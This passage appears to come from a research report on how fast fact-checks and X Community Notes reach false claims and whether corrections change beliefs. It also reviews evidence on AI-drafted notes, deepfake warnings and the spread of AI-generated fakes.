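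The median first fact-check came out four days after the narrative first appeared and three days after its peak. For about a third of the checked narratives, the first fact-check took more than a week. By the time of the median fact-check, users had written 79 percent of the posts.

Posts linking to a fact-check made up 1.2 percent of the conversation about the checked narratives. Left-leaning users wrote 80 percent of the posts that shared fact-checks of right-leaning narratives, while only 0.3 percent of right-leaning users shared any fact-check. These counts miss people who debunked a claim in their own words or read a fact-check without posting about it.

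Based on Wack and colleagues' data, fact-checks could have prevented at most roughly 11 percent of the posts, even if each had immediately ended the narrative it checked. The checked narratives accounted for 52 percent of all the posts, and about 21 percent of those posts came after the typical fact-check. The United States has more fact-checking organizations than any other country, so coverage may be thinner elsewhere.

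Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2016) reported a much shorter lag of about 13 hours in *Hoaxy*. Over about three months from October 2015, their software collected 1.3 million tweets linking to 71 fake-news sites and 155,000 linking to six fact-checking sites. They estimated the lag by shifting one series of tweet volumes against the other until the rises and falls matched best.

The 13-hour figure compares the total volumes of false stories and fact-checks being shared, so it does not measure how long it takes to check a claim. A fact-check from years earlier counts if people share it again when an old hoax returns, and a busy news day can raise both volumes. The researchers called the analysis preliminary. Four days is the better estimate of the wait for a fact-check of a new claim, while 13 hours suggests how soon people start sharing fact-checks once false stories surge.

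### Fewer projects and less money

The midterm results come from a period when fact-checking was still growing. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide on June 1, 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024 but more than twice the number at the end of 2016. In 2025 more than 30 projects stopped and only 10 started. *The Washington Post* abandoned its Fact Checker column after Glenn Kessler, who wrote it, took a buyout.

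Funding for fact-checkers has fallen more sharply than the number of projects. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would end its program of having outside organizations check posts on its platforms in the US, though the program continued in other countries. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) surveyed 141 organizations in 71 countries. On average, Meta's program supplied 34 percent of their revenue in 2025, down from 46 percent in 2024.

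Three quarters of the organizations described themselves as financially vulnerable or in crisis, and 38 percent had cut staff. Most were already small, with 62 percent having ten or fewer full-time employees. The share covering public health fell from 96 to 86 percent, and the shares covering every other topic on the list fell too. These figures probably understate the damage, because organizations that had closed could not answer the survey.

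The survey also found that 62 percent of organizations had gained audience in 2025, and more than half had built AI tools into their work, mostly for research and translation. But AI may be taking readers away. The network's director, Angie Drobnic Holan, said at a conference in June 2026 that AI-generated summaries were undercutting fact-checkers' business models (Jacobson, 2026, *At GlobalFact, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*).

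### How X decides which notes to show

Community Notes began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. X calls the volunteers contributors. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out how the main algorithm turns those ratings into a decision:

1. A contributor proposes a note for a post. At this stage, only other contributors can see it.
2. Other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The software records these as 1, 0.5 and 0.
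3. Every hour, the software finds the numbers that best fit all the ratings, using the formula: predicted rating = μ + i<sub>u</sub> + i<sub>n</sub> + f<sub>u</sub> × f<sub>n</sub>.
4. X publishes the note if i<sub>n</sub> is at least 0.40 and f<sub>n</sub> lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The note must also pass some smaller checks, such as a minimum surplus of helpful ratings.
5. After a short hold, all users can see the note under the post. Its status can still change until two weeks after the contributor wrote it.

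In the formula, μ is a baseline for all ratings, and i<sub>u</sub> is how generous a particular rater tends to be. The numbers f<sub>u</sub> and f<sub>n</sub> place the rater and the note, respectively, on the same scale of viewpoints. The software works out this scale from which people tend to rate notes alike, without being given anyone's political leaning. The last term, i<sub>n</sub>, is the part of a note's helpfulness that neither generosity nor viewpoint explains.

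A simplified example shows why this differs from a vote. Two notes each receive 200 ratings, 150 from people at +1 on the scale and 50 from people at −1. Each rater would rate an average note 0.3.

| | Note that splits the raters | Note that both groups like |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the 150 at +1 | 100 percent | 75 percent |
| Helpful ratings from the 50 at −1 | None | 75 percent |
| Helpful ratings overall | 75 percent | 75 percent |
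| Viewpoint of the note, f<sub>n</sub> | 0.5 | 0 |
| Helpfulness, i<sub>n</sub> | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Result | Not published | Published |

A simple majority vote would publish both notes. The algorithm publishes only the one that people on both sides found helpful, which stops the larger group from attaching its opinions to its opponents' posts. This is useful because contributors tend to flag content they disagree with. The published notes also seem to be accurate on at least some subjects. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 97 percent of the notes examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate.

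A correct note can fail because one side dislikes it. This is most likely with polarizing claims, such as those about an attacker's religion or immigration status.

### Why good notes wait

Agreement among raters counts for less when a note has few ratings, because the software pulls i<sub>n</sub> toward zero. Laprevotte compares this to starting every note with about nine "ghost ratings" of zero helpfulness. To be published, a note with 10 real ratings must average 0.76 above what the raters' generosity and viewpoints predict, while a note with 50 needs only 0.47. This keeps X from publishing a note because of a few lucky or coordinated ratings, but it also holds back good notes that few people have seen.

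If a rater likes a note only a little more than predicted, the extra rating raises the threshold by more than it raises the note's score. A note just above the threshold can therefore fall below it because one more person mildly approved of the note.

Laprevotte looked at about 530,000 unpublished notes that met every main condition except the 0.40 threshold. A third of them would have passed if they had kept receiving ratings like those they already had. But among such notes that were at least six months old, 44 percent received no ratings from established raters after the first day, and 69 percent received none after the third.

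X published 91,670 of the 857,256 notes that contributors wrote between November 10, 2025 and August 30, 2026, or about 11 percent. Studies measure the delay from different starting points:

- *From writing to publication:* the median is 6.2 hours and the average 21.7 hours, according to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025). A few very slow notes pull up the average.
- *From a health post to its first proposed note:* the median is 10.4 hours, and raters take another 7.2 hours to reach a verdict, according to *Beyond the Crowd* (2025). About 88 percent of the notes never get a verdict.
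- *From a post to a published note:* the average is 26 hours, in research that Laprevotte cites.

Notes are therefore much faster than the fact-checks of 2022, but they do not appear early enough to prevent much more of the sharing. Laprevotte cites research finding that notes have historically appeared after about 80 percent of a post's engagement, almost the same as the 79 percent for fact-checks. The percentages are similar because a note addresses one post, which fades within hours, while a fact-check addresses a narrative that people can restate for weeks. Notes do have an advantage in reach, because everyone who sees the post after the note is published can see the note too, and nobody has to find or share it.

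### Do notes reduce sharing?

Research seems to conflict on how much crowd-written notes reduce the spread of misinformation. Miller and colleagues cite a 2025 *PNAS* study by Slaughter and colleagues, which found that reposts fell by 46 percent after a note appeared. They also cite a 2024 study led by Yuwei Chuai, which found that notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 62 percent on average and roughly doubled the odds that authors deleted them. But Laprevotte cites another 2024 study led by Chuai, which examined the notes program's staged introduction and found only limited reductions in total engagement with misinformation.

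Slaughter and colleagues measured what happens to a post once it carries a note, while the study of the rollout tested whether engagement with misleading posts fell as X extended notes to more users. The rollout result therefore also reflects posts whose notes never appeared, and sharing that happened before notes appeared on other posts.

Both results could be right. Suppose contributors propose notes for 100 misleading posts with equal engagement. Laprevotte cites a finding that 91 percent of posts with a proposed note never show one, so 9 of the 100 would show a note. If each note appears after 80 percent of the post's engagement and cuts the rest by 46 percent, it prevents about 9 percent of that post's engagement. Across all 100 posts, the reduction is less than 1 percent, which would be very hard to detect amid ordinary changes in what people share. Even if the nine posts with notes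 attracted half of all the engagement, the reduction would be less than 5 percent.

Like the studies of official denials, both kinds of study have to estimate how much sharing there would have been without the correction. A study of the whole program also has to separate the effect of notes from the effects of other changes on the platform at the time.

Neither result settles how well notes work in an emergency. VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation* describes a finding by the think tank Demos that, during the riots that followed the Southport killings, notes were largely invisible to users and failed to reduce the harm from false information.

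### Notes on other platforms

Other companies have copied the idea. Meta built its version for Facebook, Instagram and Threads on X's open-source algorithm. YouTube and TikTok have tested similar features.

Meta's version began slowly, having published 6 percent of more than 15,000 proposed notes as of September 2025, according to Engadget's *Meta asks the Oversight Board to weigh in (a little)*. A year later, Meta said that its US program had 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, and that over 200 million people had seen a note in July 2026. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, points out that this is only about 0.036 published notes per contributor. The figures don't show which claims the notes addressed or how soon they appeared.

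*Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that only 3 percent of the Instagram posts fact-checked by the US bureau of the news agency AFP since April 2025 carried a note. The equivalent figure on X was 20.5 percent. The posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud. Meta replied that it now adds notes to twice as many posts a day as it labeled under the old program, and that its system needs time to develop.

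Both statements can be true, since contributors may write many notes on subjects that fact-checkers ignore. Notes will look worse when compared against the claims AFP chose to check than against a random sample of false posts. But the AFP comparison does show that Meta's volunteers are not covering the same claims, so a larger number of notes is weak evidence that they have replaced the fact-checkers.

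In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, and it may end fact-checking there too. The Oversight Board (2026), which Meta set up to review its content decisions, urged the company not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking. The board had already advised Meta that notes could add to the harm in countries with repressive governments, ongoing conflicts or large disinformation networks.

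The algorithm helps explain this concern because it depends on large numbers of people with different viewpoints rating honestly. If critics of a government are afraid to rate notes, the algorithm may find agreement only among people willing to be seen taking part. In a country with several hostile groups, a single scale of viewpoints may also miss the divisions that matter.

### Notes drafted by AI

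*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting AI write notes while only people rated them. X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. Anyone can now build one, but it must pass automated quality checks before human contributors see its notes. X then limits how many notes it can submit based on its success rate, which is calculated from the number of its notes published minus the number raters found unhelpful. An AI writer with a 10 percent success rate may submit 50 notes a day, and one with a 20 percent rate may submit 500.

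The largest AI writer is X's own Community Writer. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, describe how it operates:

1. It collects posts that users have flagged, either by requesting a note or by asking Grok whether the post is true.
2. A model predicts which posts are likely to earn a published note.
3. Two versions of Grok search the web and draft notes, or decline if the post needs no correction or they cannot find good enough sources.
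4. Other models reject weak drafts, for example by comparing a picture in the post with the picture in the source.
5. After submission, the software watches the ratings and deletes notes that are unlikely to succeed.

In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41 percent of the proposed notes and 52 percent of the published ones. Its notes received only 22 percent of the ratings, partly because it deletes unsuccessful notes early. Among posts with a published note, 42 percent had only AI-written notes and 30 percent had only human-written ones.

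X published 86 percent more notes a day in September 2026 than it had a year earlier. AI probably accounts for much of the increase, but not necessarily all of it, because in November 2025 X also introduced a second scoring model that can publish notes with fewer ratings. The 42 percent figure also doesn't show that those posts would otherwise have gone without notes, because a volunteer who sees a good AI note has little reason to write another.

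The evidence on speed is mixed. When the Community Writer and someone else both proposed notes for a post, the Community Writer was first 60 percent of the time. But people still have to rate a note before readers see it, so proposing one first may not get it to readers much sooner. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), an independent field test, found that an AI writer's published notes took a median of 7.4 hours to pass, compared with 5.9 hours for human notes, though the difference could have been due to chance.

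| Outcome in the field test | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 13.1 percent | 18.0 percent |
| Rated unhelpful | 1.1 percent | 4.1 percent |
| Median hours to publication | 7.4 | 5.9 |

The lower publication rate doesn't necessarily mean that the AI notes were worse. The AI writer submitted its notes later, so fewer people rated them, and the algorithm penalizes notes with few ratings. The AI writer also had a higher publication rate than 85 percent of individual human writers. This is possible because a few skilled and prolific volunteers can raise the human average well above what most people achieve.

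AI has not increased the supply of human raters. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that submitted notes rose 1.59 times between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell 35 percent, which implies that total ratings rose only about 3 percent. Because contributors' attention is spread across far more notes, careful selection by AI writers is more valuable and careless mass submission is more harmful.

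Changing the algorithm could let X publish more notes from the same ratings. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when its ratings are at least as strong, on several measures, as those of five notes that X has already published. The rule also has safeguards against notes that resemble rejected ones. In a replay of past data, adding the rule to X's existing system would have increased the number of published notes by 39 percent. Randomly chosen raters judged the added notes about as helpful as those that only X's system published, though less helpful than X's published notes overall.

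For notes that both systems published, however, the median time saved was only 0.9 hours, which is small compared with an average delay of 26 hours. The rule would also make it easier for a few coordinated accounts to get a note published.

Both human and AI writers still need sources to cite. Miller and colleagues mention research showing that community notes tend to build on professional fact-checks when they address common false claims, so cuts at fact-checking organizations could eventually weaken notes as well. Early in a disaster, an AI writer that declines to write without good sources will have to wait for information from officials, reporters and residents, as human writers do.

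## Whether corrections change beliefs and behavior

People can keep believing a rumor after reading a correction, or accept the correction without changing their behavior. Researchers therefore have to distinguish a correction's effects on belief in a claim, attitudes based on that claim, sharing, and other actions. The effect on belief is the clearest.

### Belief in the claim

The most pessimistic recent evidence comes from Chan and Albarracin's *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* (2023), which pooled 74 reports with 60,861 participants. They concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science had, on average, failed. After they fixed some errors in the data, the average effect was d = 0.11, small enough to be chance. (The statistic d is the gap between two groups' average answers, measured in standard deviations.)

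Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, traced this result to pooling two different measures. Suppose people rate their belief in a false claim from 0 to 100. Those who never saw the claim average 30, those who saw it average 60, and those who saw it and then a correction average 45. The correction removed 15 points of belief, and 15 points of the false claim's effect remained. Chan and Albarracin counted the first number as a success (+15) and the second as a failure (−15), which average to zero. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compared this to deciding that a diet had no effect because someone who wanted to lose ten pounds lost five.

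In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) answered that they had wanted to know whether corrections win out over misinformation, and that only 28 percent of the experiments had measured the effects of both. They estimate the effect of the correction alone at d = 0.39, which means that the typical person who saw a correction held a more accurate belief than roughly 65 percent of those who saw only the falsehood. The true effect may be smaller, because the pattern of results suggests that researchers have not published some experiments in which corrections failed.

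Corrections seem to have less effect on subjects tied to identity. *Fact-Checking*, a meta-analysis covering 20,963 people, found an effect of d = 0.29 for political fact-checks. *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs* found an average effect of 0.16, though it covered other methods as well as corrections. Simmons distrusts all such averages because the studies they combine differ so much.

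Large experiments that use the same design in many places avoid that problem. Porter, Velez and Wood (2023), in *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries*, showed 10,600 people false claims about vaccines, such as the claim that some permanently alter human DNA. Some participants also saw a real fact-check. The fact-checks improved the accuracy of beliefs by 0.16 points on a four-point scale, while the false claims alone worsened it by 0.09. People who already distrusted vaccines changed their beliefs least.

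The test closest to crisis conditions took place in November 2022 in Russia, Ukraine and three nearby countries. In *Correcting misinformation about the Russia-Ukraine War reduces false beliefs*, Porter, Scott and colleagues (2024) gave 3,946 people up to three Russian-language fact-checks of pro-Kremlin claims. Belief in the claims fell by 0.21 points on a five-point scale. Most of the drop came from participants in Russia and Ukraine, so people close to a war could still be corrected. One of the 15 fact-checks, in Kazakhstan, increased belief in the false claim, possibly by chance.

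In *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* (2025), Altay, Andı and colleagues showed 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom real Facebook posts, some with a brief comment from another user calling the post false. The comments reduced belief by between 1 and 11 percent, and most of the reductions could have been due to chance. Adding a link to a news organization's fact-check made no clear difference. British participants believed so little of the misinformation to begin with that corrections could hardly reduce their belief further.

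Beliefs shifted much more among Allport and Postman's wartime students. According to Zubiaga and colleagues' summary of the study, 69 percent of the group questioned before Roosevelt's speech thought the losses at Pearl Harbor exceeded the official figure, compared with 46 percent of the group questioned five days later, after the speech. Comparing whole groups avoids the problem of who chose to hear the speech, but other news during those five days could also have changed minds.

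### Why a retracted claim keeps its influence

Corrections rarely remove the whole effect of a falsehood. People who have read a clear and credible correction still rely on the false claim when they reason about the event, which psychologists call the continued influence effect.

The leading explanation concerns what psychologists call mental models, the causal stories people build to make sense of events. Suppose drivers see that police have closed the road to a bridge and hear that the bridge has collapsed, which explains the closure. If the council says only that the bridge is standing, the closure has no explanation, and some drivers will go back to believing the bridge collapsed. If the council adds that police closed the road to remove a fallen tree, drivers can explain the closure without the collapse. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* recommends corrections that supply an alternative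 explanation along with the denial.

Early in an emergency, nobody may know the true account that would replace a rumor. After the 2013 marathon bombing, the Boston police could have said that Sunil Tripathi was not a suspect hours before they could name the men who were. A fast denial is therefore likely to be less effective, even when it is true.

The effect of a correction also fades. Two weeks after the vaccine experiment, Porter and colleagues measured only 39 percent of the original gain, and that remainder narrowly missed statistical significance. Memory seems to be part of the reason. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* found that corrections lasted longest when they showed the false headline together with the true one, largely because people were better at recognizing later that the claim had been corrected. *Time is the fire in which message effects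 burn* (2026) found that simple reminders also made corrections last longer. Fading matters less for short-lived rumors, such as one about an evacuation route, than for rumors that return after every disaster.

### Attitudes

People often correct a factual belief without changing the opinion it supported. In the vaccine experiment, Porter and colleagues detected no effect of the fact-checks on attitudes toward vaccines. The experiment could usually detect a shift of 0.055 standard deviations, so any effect was probably tiny. In the wartime experiment, participants who saw three fact-checks supported Russia and Ukraine about as much as those who saw none.

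This is to be expected if an opinion rests on many beliefs and loyalties, and the corrected claim is only one of them. It also fits the Southport case, in which riots continued for days after the press published the suspect's real name. A correction can protect a person whom a rumor has falsely accused without reducing hostility toward the group the rumor was meant to discredit.

### Sharing

Experimenters usually ask people whether they would share a post, and their answers may not match their behavior. In Altay and colleagues' experiment, user corrections reduced stated willingness to share by 2 to 12 percent, but most social media users rarely post news.

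Records of real behavior are better evidence. In *Rumor Cascades* (2014), Friggeri, Adamic and colleagues examined what happened on Facebook after someone commented on a shared rumor with a link to the debunking site Snopes. People who had shared the rumor became more likely to delete their post. But the largest rumors collected hundreds of these comments and kept spreading, because a comment under one copy does not correct the others. Zubiaga and colleagues point out that this method covers only rumors Snopes had investigated.

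Cagé, Gallo and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-Checking and Misinformation*, come closer to measuring cause and effect. According to Indicator's *An 18 month study found that fact checking on Facebook reduced engagement*, one of the researchers worked for 18 months as a fact-checker at the French news agency AFP and recorded 944 false stories that its staff considered. The team compared the stories AFP checked with similar ones it did not, often for lack of time or definitive evidence.

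Fact-checks reduced the circulation of a story on Facebook by about 8 percent, and the whole effect came from stories rated "False". Users deleted posts more than twice as often after a fact-check, and those whose posts had appeared in a checked story became less likely to share misinformation later. The 8 percent reflects both users' choices and Facebook's decisions to label posts rated false and show them to fewer people, so a fact-check without a platform's help would probably do less. Stories that AFP dropped because it could not find evidence may also have spread differently from the ones it checked.

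### When a denial empties the shelves

Evidence is most limited on whether corrections change behavior. In the ten-country experiment, fact-checks had no detectable effect on people's intention to get vaccinated, but this part of the study could have missed a modest effect.

In late February 2020, a rumor spread in Japan that the coronavirus epidemic would cause a toilet paper shortage. Factories had plenty, but deliveries could not keep up with demand, and many stores ran out. In *Corrective Information Does Not Necessarily Curb Social Disruption*, Iizuka, Toriumi and colleagues (2021) compared tweets from 19 days with sales at 1,200 supermarkets. They sorted widely shared tweets into those spreading the rumor, those denying it and those reporting that stores had sold out. They then used the number of followers of everyone who retweeted these messages to estimate how many people could have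 seen each kind.

| Possible viewers of | Number | Estimated contribution to extra sales |
|---|---|---|
| Denials only | 112.4 million | 6.0 |
| Denials and sold-out reports | 6.0 million | 4.7 |
| The rumor only | 0.3 million | 1.9 |
| Sold-out reports only | 3.0 million | 1.3 |
| The rumor and denials | 0.3 million | 0.8 |

The sales figures are the sum of each day's increase over the previous year, so 1.0 equals one extra day of normal sales. Per viewer, the rumor had more than 100 times the effect of a denial. But about 360 times as many people could have seen only denials, so in the model denials account for three times as much of the buying as the rumor does.

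A denial can cause a run on a product because buyers respond to one another as well as to the facts. Suppose a store serves 1,000 households, normally sells 100 packs of toilet paper a day and receives 120. The rumor reaches 20 households, and half of them buy an extra pack, so the store sells 110 and nobody notices. Then a denial reaches all 1,000 households. Nearly all of them believe it, but 5 percent buy an extra pack in case other people panic. Demand rises to 160, the shelf is empty by the afternoon, and photographs of it persuade more people to hurry. Those 50 households may all have acted sensibly, even if they knew that the factories were full.

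Using their model, Iizuka and colleagues estimated that extra sales would have been about 40 percent lower if only people who had already seen the rumor had passed on the denials. In the model, more denials reduced buying only when more than 2 percent of the people who had seen only the rumor retweeted it. The actual figure was 0.19 percent.

These results do not prove that denials emptied the shelves. Users had more reason to post denials on days when stores were crowded, so buying may have caused denials, and television coverage could have driven both. Nineteen days of sales data are too few to separate these explanations. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it applies to fuel, cash and anything else that can run out because people fear it will. It does not apply to the "harmful rain" rumor in Japan, because people who learned that the rain was safe had no reason to fear what others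 believed about it. For a shortage rumor, it would probably help to say when the next delivery will arrive and how many packs each customer may buy, because that addresses the worry that other shoppers will buy everything.

### Corrections of AI-made material

Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, ran two experiments with a total of 1,223 Americans. Participants read a one-sided article arguing that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone, which the researchers had compiled from ChatGPT's answers. The article shifted their views by similar amounts whether the byline named ChatGPT or a human.

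In both experiments, some participants first read a warning that AI systems can be biased and invent evidence. The warning lowered their trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. In the second experiment, some participants read a 77-word debunking after the article, which called it misleading and summarized criticisms of the theory. The debunking alone reduced the article's influence by d = 0.36, compared with a statistically uncertain 0.25 for the warning alone. Only participants who read both gave answers that the researchers could not distinguish from those of people who had never read the article.

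The difference between the debunking and the warning was small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that debunking works better. It does suggest that general suspicion of AI is a poor substitute for knowing what is wrong with a particular claim. The questions also asked about economic opinions, which may be harder to correct than a report about a bridge.

Deepfake videos keep much of their influence even when people know they are fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made videos in which an invented official admits taking a bribe and an invented vegan influencer admits eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that the particular video was a deepfake. The table gives the percentage who judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

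| Experiment | No warning | Specific warning | Warned and agreed that it was fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Official (175 people) | Not tested | 53 | 54 |
| 2: Official (275 people) | 86 | 47 | 45 |
| 3: Influencer (223 people) | 88 | 56 | 50 |

The last figure for Experiment 2 includes people who saw only a general warning that deepfakes exist. When background noise covered the official's confession, 10 to 12 percent judged him guilty. The warning therefore removed around half of the video's effect in Experiment 2.

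*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, each with 1,250 Britons, in which a deepfake witness accused an invented politician of a hit-and-run. Warnings made viewers less sure that the politician was guilty, but even a warning combined with an introduction describing the witness as a convicted fraudster removed only about half of the deepfake's effect.

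Both studies used fictional scenarios, which may exaggerate the problem. Participants knew nothing about the official or the politician beyond a short introduction, and some may have treated the video as part of the story they had been asked to judge. Neither study offered another suspect, so the warning left the kind of gap in the explanation that encourages continued influence. Someone correcting a real rumor can often give more information, for example that the politician was giving a speech in another city at the time.

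### What experiments leave out

Experiments measure how a correction affects people who see it, but outside the laboratory few people look for fact-checks, and most false claims never get one. In the vaccine study, participants who received a video could not immediately skip it. If only one person in ten had seen the vaccine corrections, the average gain across the population would have been 0.016 points instead of 0.16. Roosevelt's speech had a much larger audience. If the separate figures for students who did and did not know of the speech are right, about nine in ten students in the second group knew of it.

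The timing is also unrealistic. Participants usually read the correction moments after the falsehood, whereas the median false rumor in Zubiaga and colleagues' sample took more than 14 hours to settle. By that time people may have repeated it, argued for it or acted on it. Warnings in the deepfake experiments appeared alone on the screen, for at least five seconds in the case of the hit-and-run video, whereas users can easily miss a small label in a feed. Researchers who test real fact-checks also have to leave out claims that nobody was able to check.

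Some omissions may instead lead these experiments to understate the effect of corrections. Most tested a single fixed text from a stranger or an unfamiliar organization. During an emergency, people may hear the same denial from the police, a local reporter and a neighbor who has been to the bridge, and they can ask the neighbor or an AI assistant follow-up questions.

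## Whether AI-made fakes spread and are corrected differently

Evidence on AI fakes is newer and thinner than evidence on older rumors. It suggests that AI fakes draw somewhat more attention than other misleading pictures and videos, and that correctors take longer to notice them but agree about them more readily. But the figures cover only fakes that someone caught, and undetected ones may behave differently.

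### Pictures and videos with Community Notes

Chrysidis and colleagues started with the 1.8 million Community Notes that contributors wrote about misleading posts between January 2021 and January 2026. They kept the notes that mentioned a picture or video and retrieved the posts, which left about 66,000 note-post pairs for images and 86,000 for video. They used keywords and an AI model to sort the pairs by type. They checked 600 pairs by hand and found that about nine in ten labels were right.

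| | Miscaptioned | Edited | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of image pairs | 60.2 percent | 23.3 percent | 16.3 percent |
| Share of video pairs | 75.6 percent | 9.3 percent | 12.8 percent |
| Share of viral images, relative to share of all images | 0.91 | 1.02 | 1.56 |
| Share of viral videos, relative to share of all videos | 0.97 | 1.13 | 1.25 |
| Median hours to an image's first note | 9.4 | 8.5 | 11.7 |
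| Median hours to a video's first note | 9.1 | 9.8 | 11.3 |
| Images with a note that reached a verdict | 28.4 percent | 30.4 percent | 30.5 percent |
| Videos with a note that reached a verdict | 29.5 percent | 29.9 percent | 36.2 percent |

The researchers called a post viral if its reposts, likes and replies put it in the top 1 percent for that month. In a month when AI made 16 percent of the images with notes, a factor of 1.56 means that it made about 25 percent of the viral ones. The collection has roughly 1,000 to 2,000 images a month, depending on whether one counts posts or notes, so only 10 to 20 would be viral. The advantage for AI images therefore amounts to one or two extra viral images a month, but it appeared in most months, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

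AI-generated posts drew more likes relative to reposts and replies than miscaptioned posts did. Bystanders usually dispute a claim in a reply or a repost, so people see fewer objections to a fake that others only like. Some likes may also come from people who knew the picture was AI-generated and enjoyed it anyway, in which case virality overstates how many people the fakes fooled.

The extra wait of about two hours for a note matters little. For the slow rumor in the earlier example, whose sharing halves every 16 hours, the wait reduces the sharing a correction can still prevent by about a tenth. For the fast rumor, it more than halves that amount, but only 4 percent of the rumor's sharing remains after nine hours anyway. The first note may also not be the first correction. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that users correct misleading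 posts in the comments before contributors write notes.

Raters reached a verdict more often on notes for AI-generated videos than on notes for miscaptioned ones. Among notes with a verdict, they found 81 percent helpful for AI-generated videos and 71 percent for miscaptioned ones. Very roughly, then, 29 percent of the AI-generated videos ended up with a visible note, compared with 21 percent of the miscaptioned ones.

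Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that raters agree more easily because AI images still contain visible errors and because contributors can cite checking tools. This fits how X approves notes, since people on opposite political sides can agree that a hand has six fingers. But the same figures could appear if contributors mostly flag unconvincing fakes. Suppose that users post 100 AI-generated videos, half of them with obvious flaws, and contributors write notes on all 50 flawed videos but only 10 of the others. If raters reach a verdict on 40 percent of the flawed videos with notes and 15 percent of the convincing ones, then 36 percent of the videos with notes have a verdict, as in the real data, but only about 22 percent of all the videos do.

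The easy agreement may not last, because the AI-image detectors the researchers tested caught a shrinking share of fakes between 2023 and 2025. The collection also leaves out posts that users had deleted. Notes seem to make deletion more likely, so some of the most successful corrections are probably missing.

### What Full Fact found in its own archive

Researchers from Full Fact and the University of Westminster drew the 112 items in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* from fact-checks in which Full Fact had confirmed or suspected AI use. These cases made up 24 percent of its fact-checks during the study's 15 months, up from 8 percent a year earlier.

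Full Fact chooses what to check, so this increase doesn't prove that AI fakes tripled. But other counts also suggest an increase. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* found that AI-related terms appeared in just over 1 percent of the Community Notes written in the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Chrysidis and colleagues found them in about 11 percent of the notes in their collection. Their collection covers only pictures and videos, which explains part of the gap.

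The 24 percent figure also depends on how much proof a researcher requires. Full Fact was unequivocal about the use of AI in only 33 of the 112 cases, and it used wording close to "almost certainly" in another 13. If the 112 cases were 24 percent of its output, it published about 470 fact-checks, so the unequivocal cases were about 7 percent of the total, or about 10 percent with the other 13 included. Audio was especially hard to judge, because a skilled impersonator can sound like a cloned voice.

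Fact-checkers can show that a fake's claim is false without knowing how the fake was made. They found visible or audible glitches in 68 of the cases. In 63 they found details that contradicted known facts, such as Venezuela's captured president, Nicolás Maduro, wearing the wrong clothes. In 60 they noted that no credible source had reported the supposed event, and in 32 the person or company concerned gave evidence. These last three methods will still work when fakes no longer have glitches, as long as someone knows the facts and is willing to share them.

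The researchers judged that 66 of the 112 items had little or no potential to cause specific harm:

- Too few people believed 24 of them.
- Another 19 were about trivial subjects.
- In 17, the error was too narrow to mislead anyone about anything important.
- In the remaining 6, the people who believed the claim lacked the means or the motive to act on it.

The other 46 included an image of a "migrant mob" wielding axes in a Birmingham hospital, which drew more than 1.7 million views. The ratings are judgments of potential harm that Full Fact's own staff made with a scoring model. Nobody measured what people did after seeing the fakes.

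Audience size was a poor guide to harm. The researchers rated more than half of the 22 items with at least a million views as having little or no potential for harm. A fake video in which the MP George Freeman appeared to defect to Reform UK had only about 2,000 views, yet it came up at Prime Minister's Questions.

These results support the skeptics' view that most AI fakes do little damage. Full Fact prefers to check claims that matter, so its sample should, if anything, be more harmful than average. But its fact-checkers often drop investigations that reach no conclusion, which means the sample underrepresents the fakes that are hardest to expose.

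### Five cases, from first post to correction

On May 22, 2023, Twitter users shared a picture of black smoke beside a building and said it showed an explosion near the Pentagon.

- **8:42 a.m.** A verified account that calls itself a news organization posts the picture. Saliba (2023), in *How verified accounts helped make fake images of a Pentagon explosion*, could not confirm that this was the first post.
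- **Just after 9:00.** The account OSINTdefender posts it. FOX43 treats this as the original.
- **10:06 to 10:10.** The Dow Jones stock index falls about 80 points. It recovers by 10:13.
- **Just before 10:30.** The Arlington fire department tweets that there has been no explosion.

The official denial came about an hour and three quarters after the earliest known post. *Fake photo used in claim that the Pentagon was attacked* (Kertscher, 2023) cites a news report that puts the delay at under 20 minutes, presumably counting from a later post. Kertscher also found that one user who had spread the claim backtracked after 11 minutes. Nick Waters, of the investigative group Bellingcat, told reporters it took seconds to see that the building looked nothing like the Pentagon.

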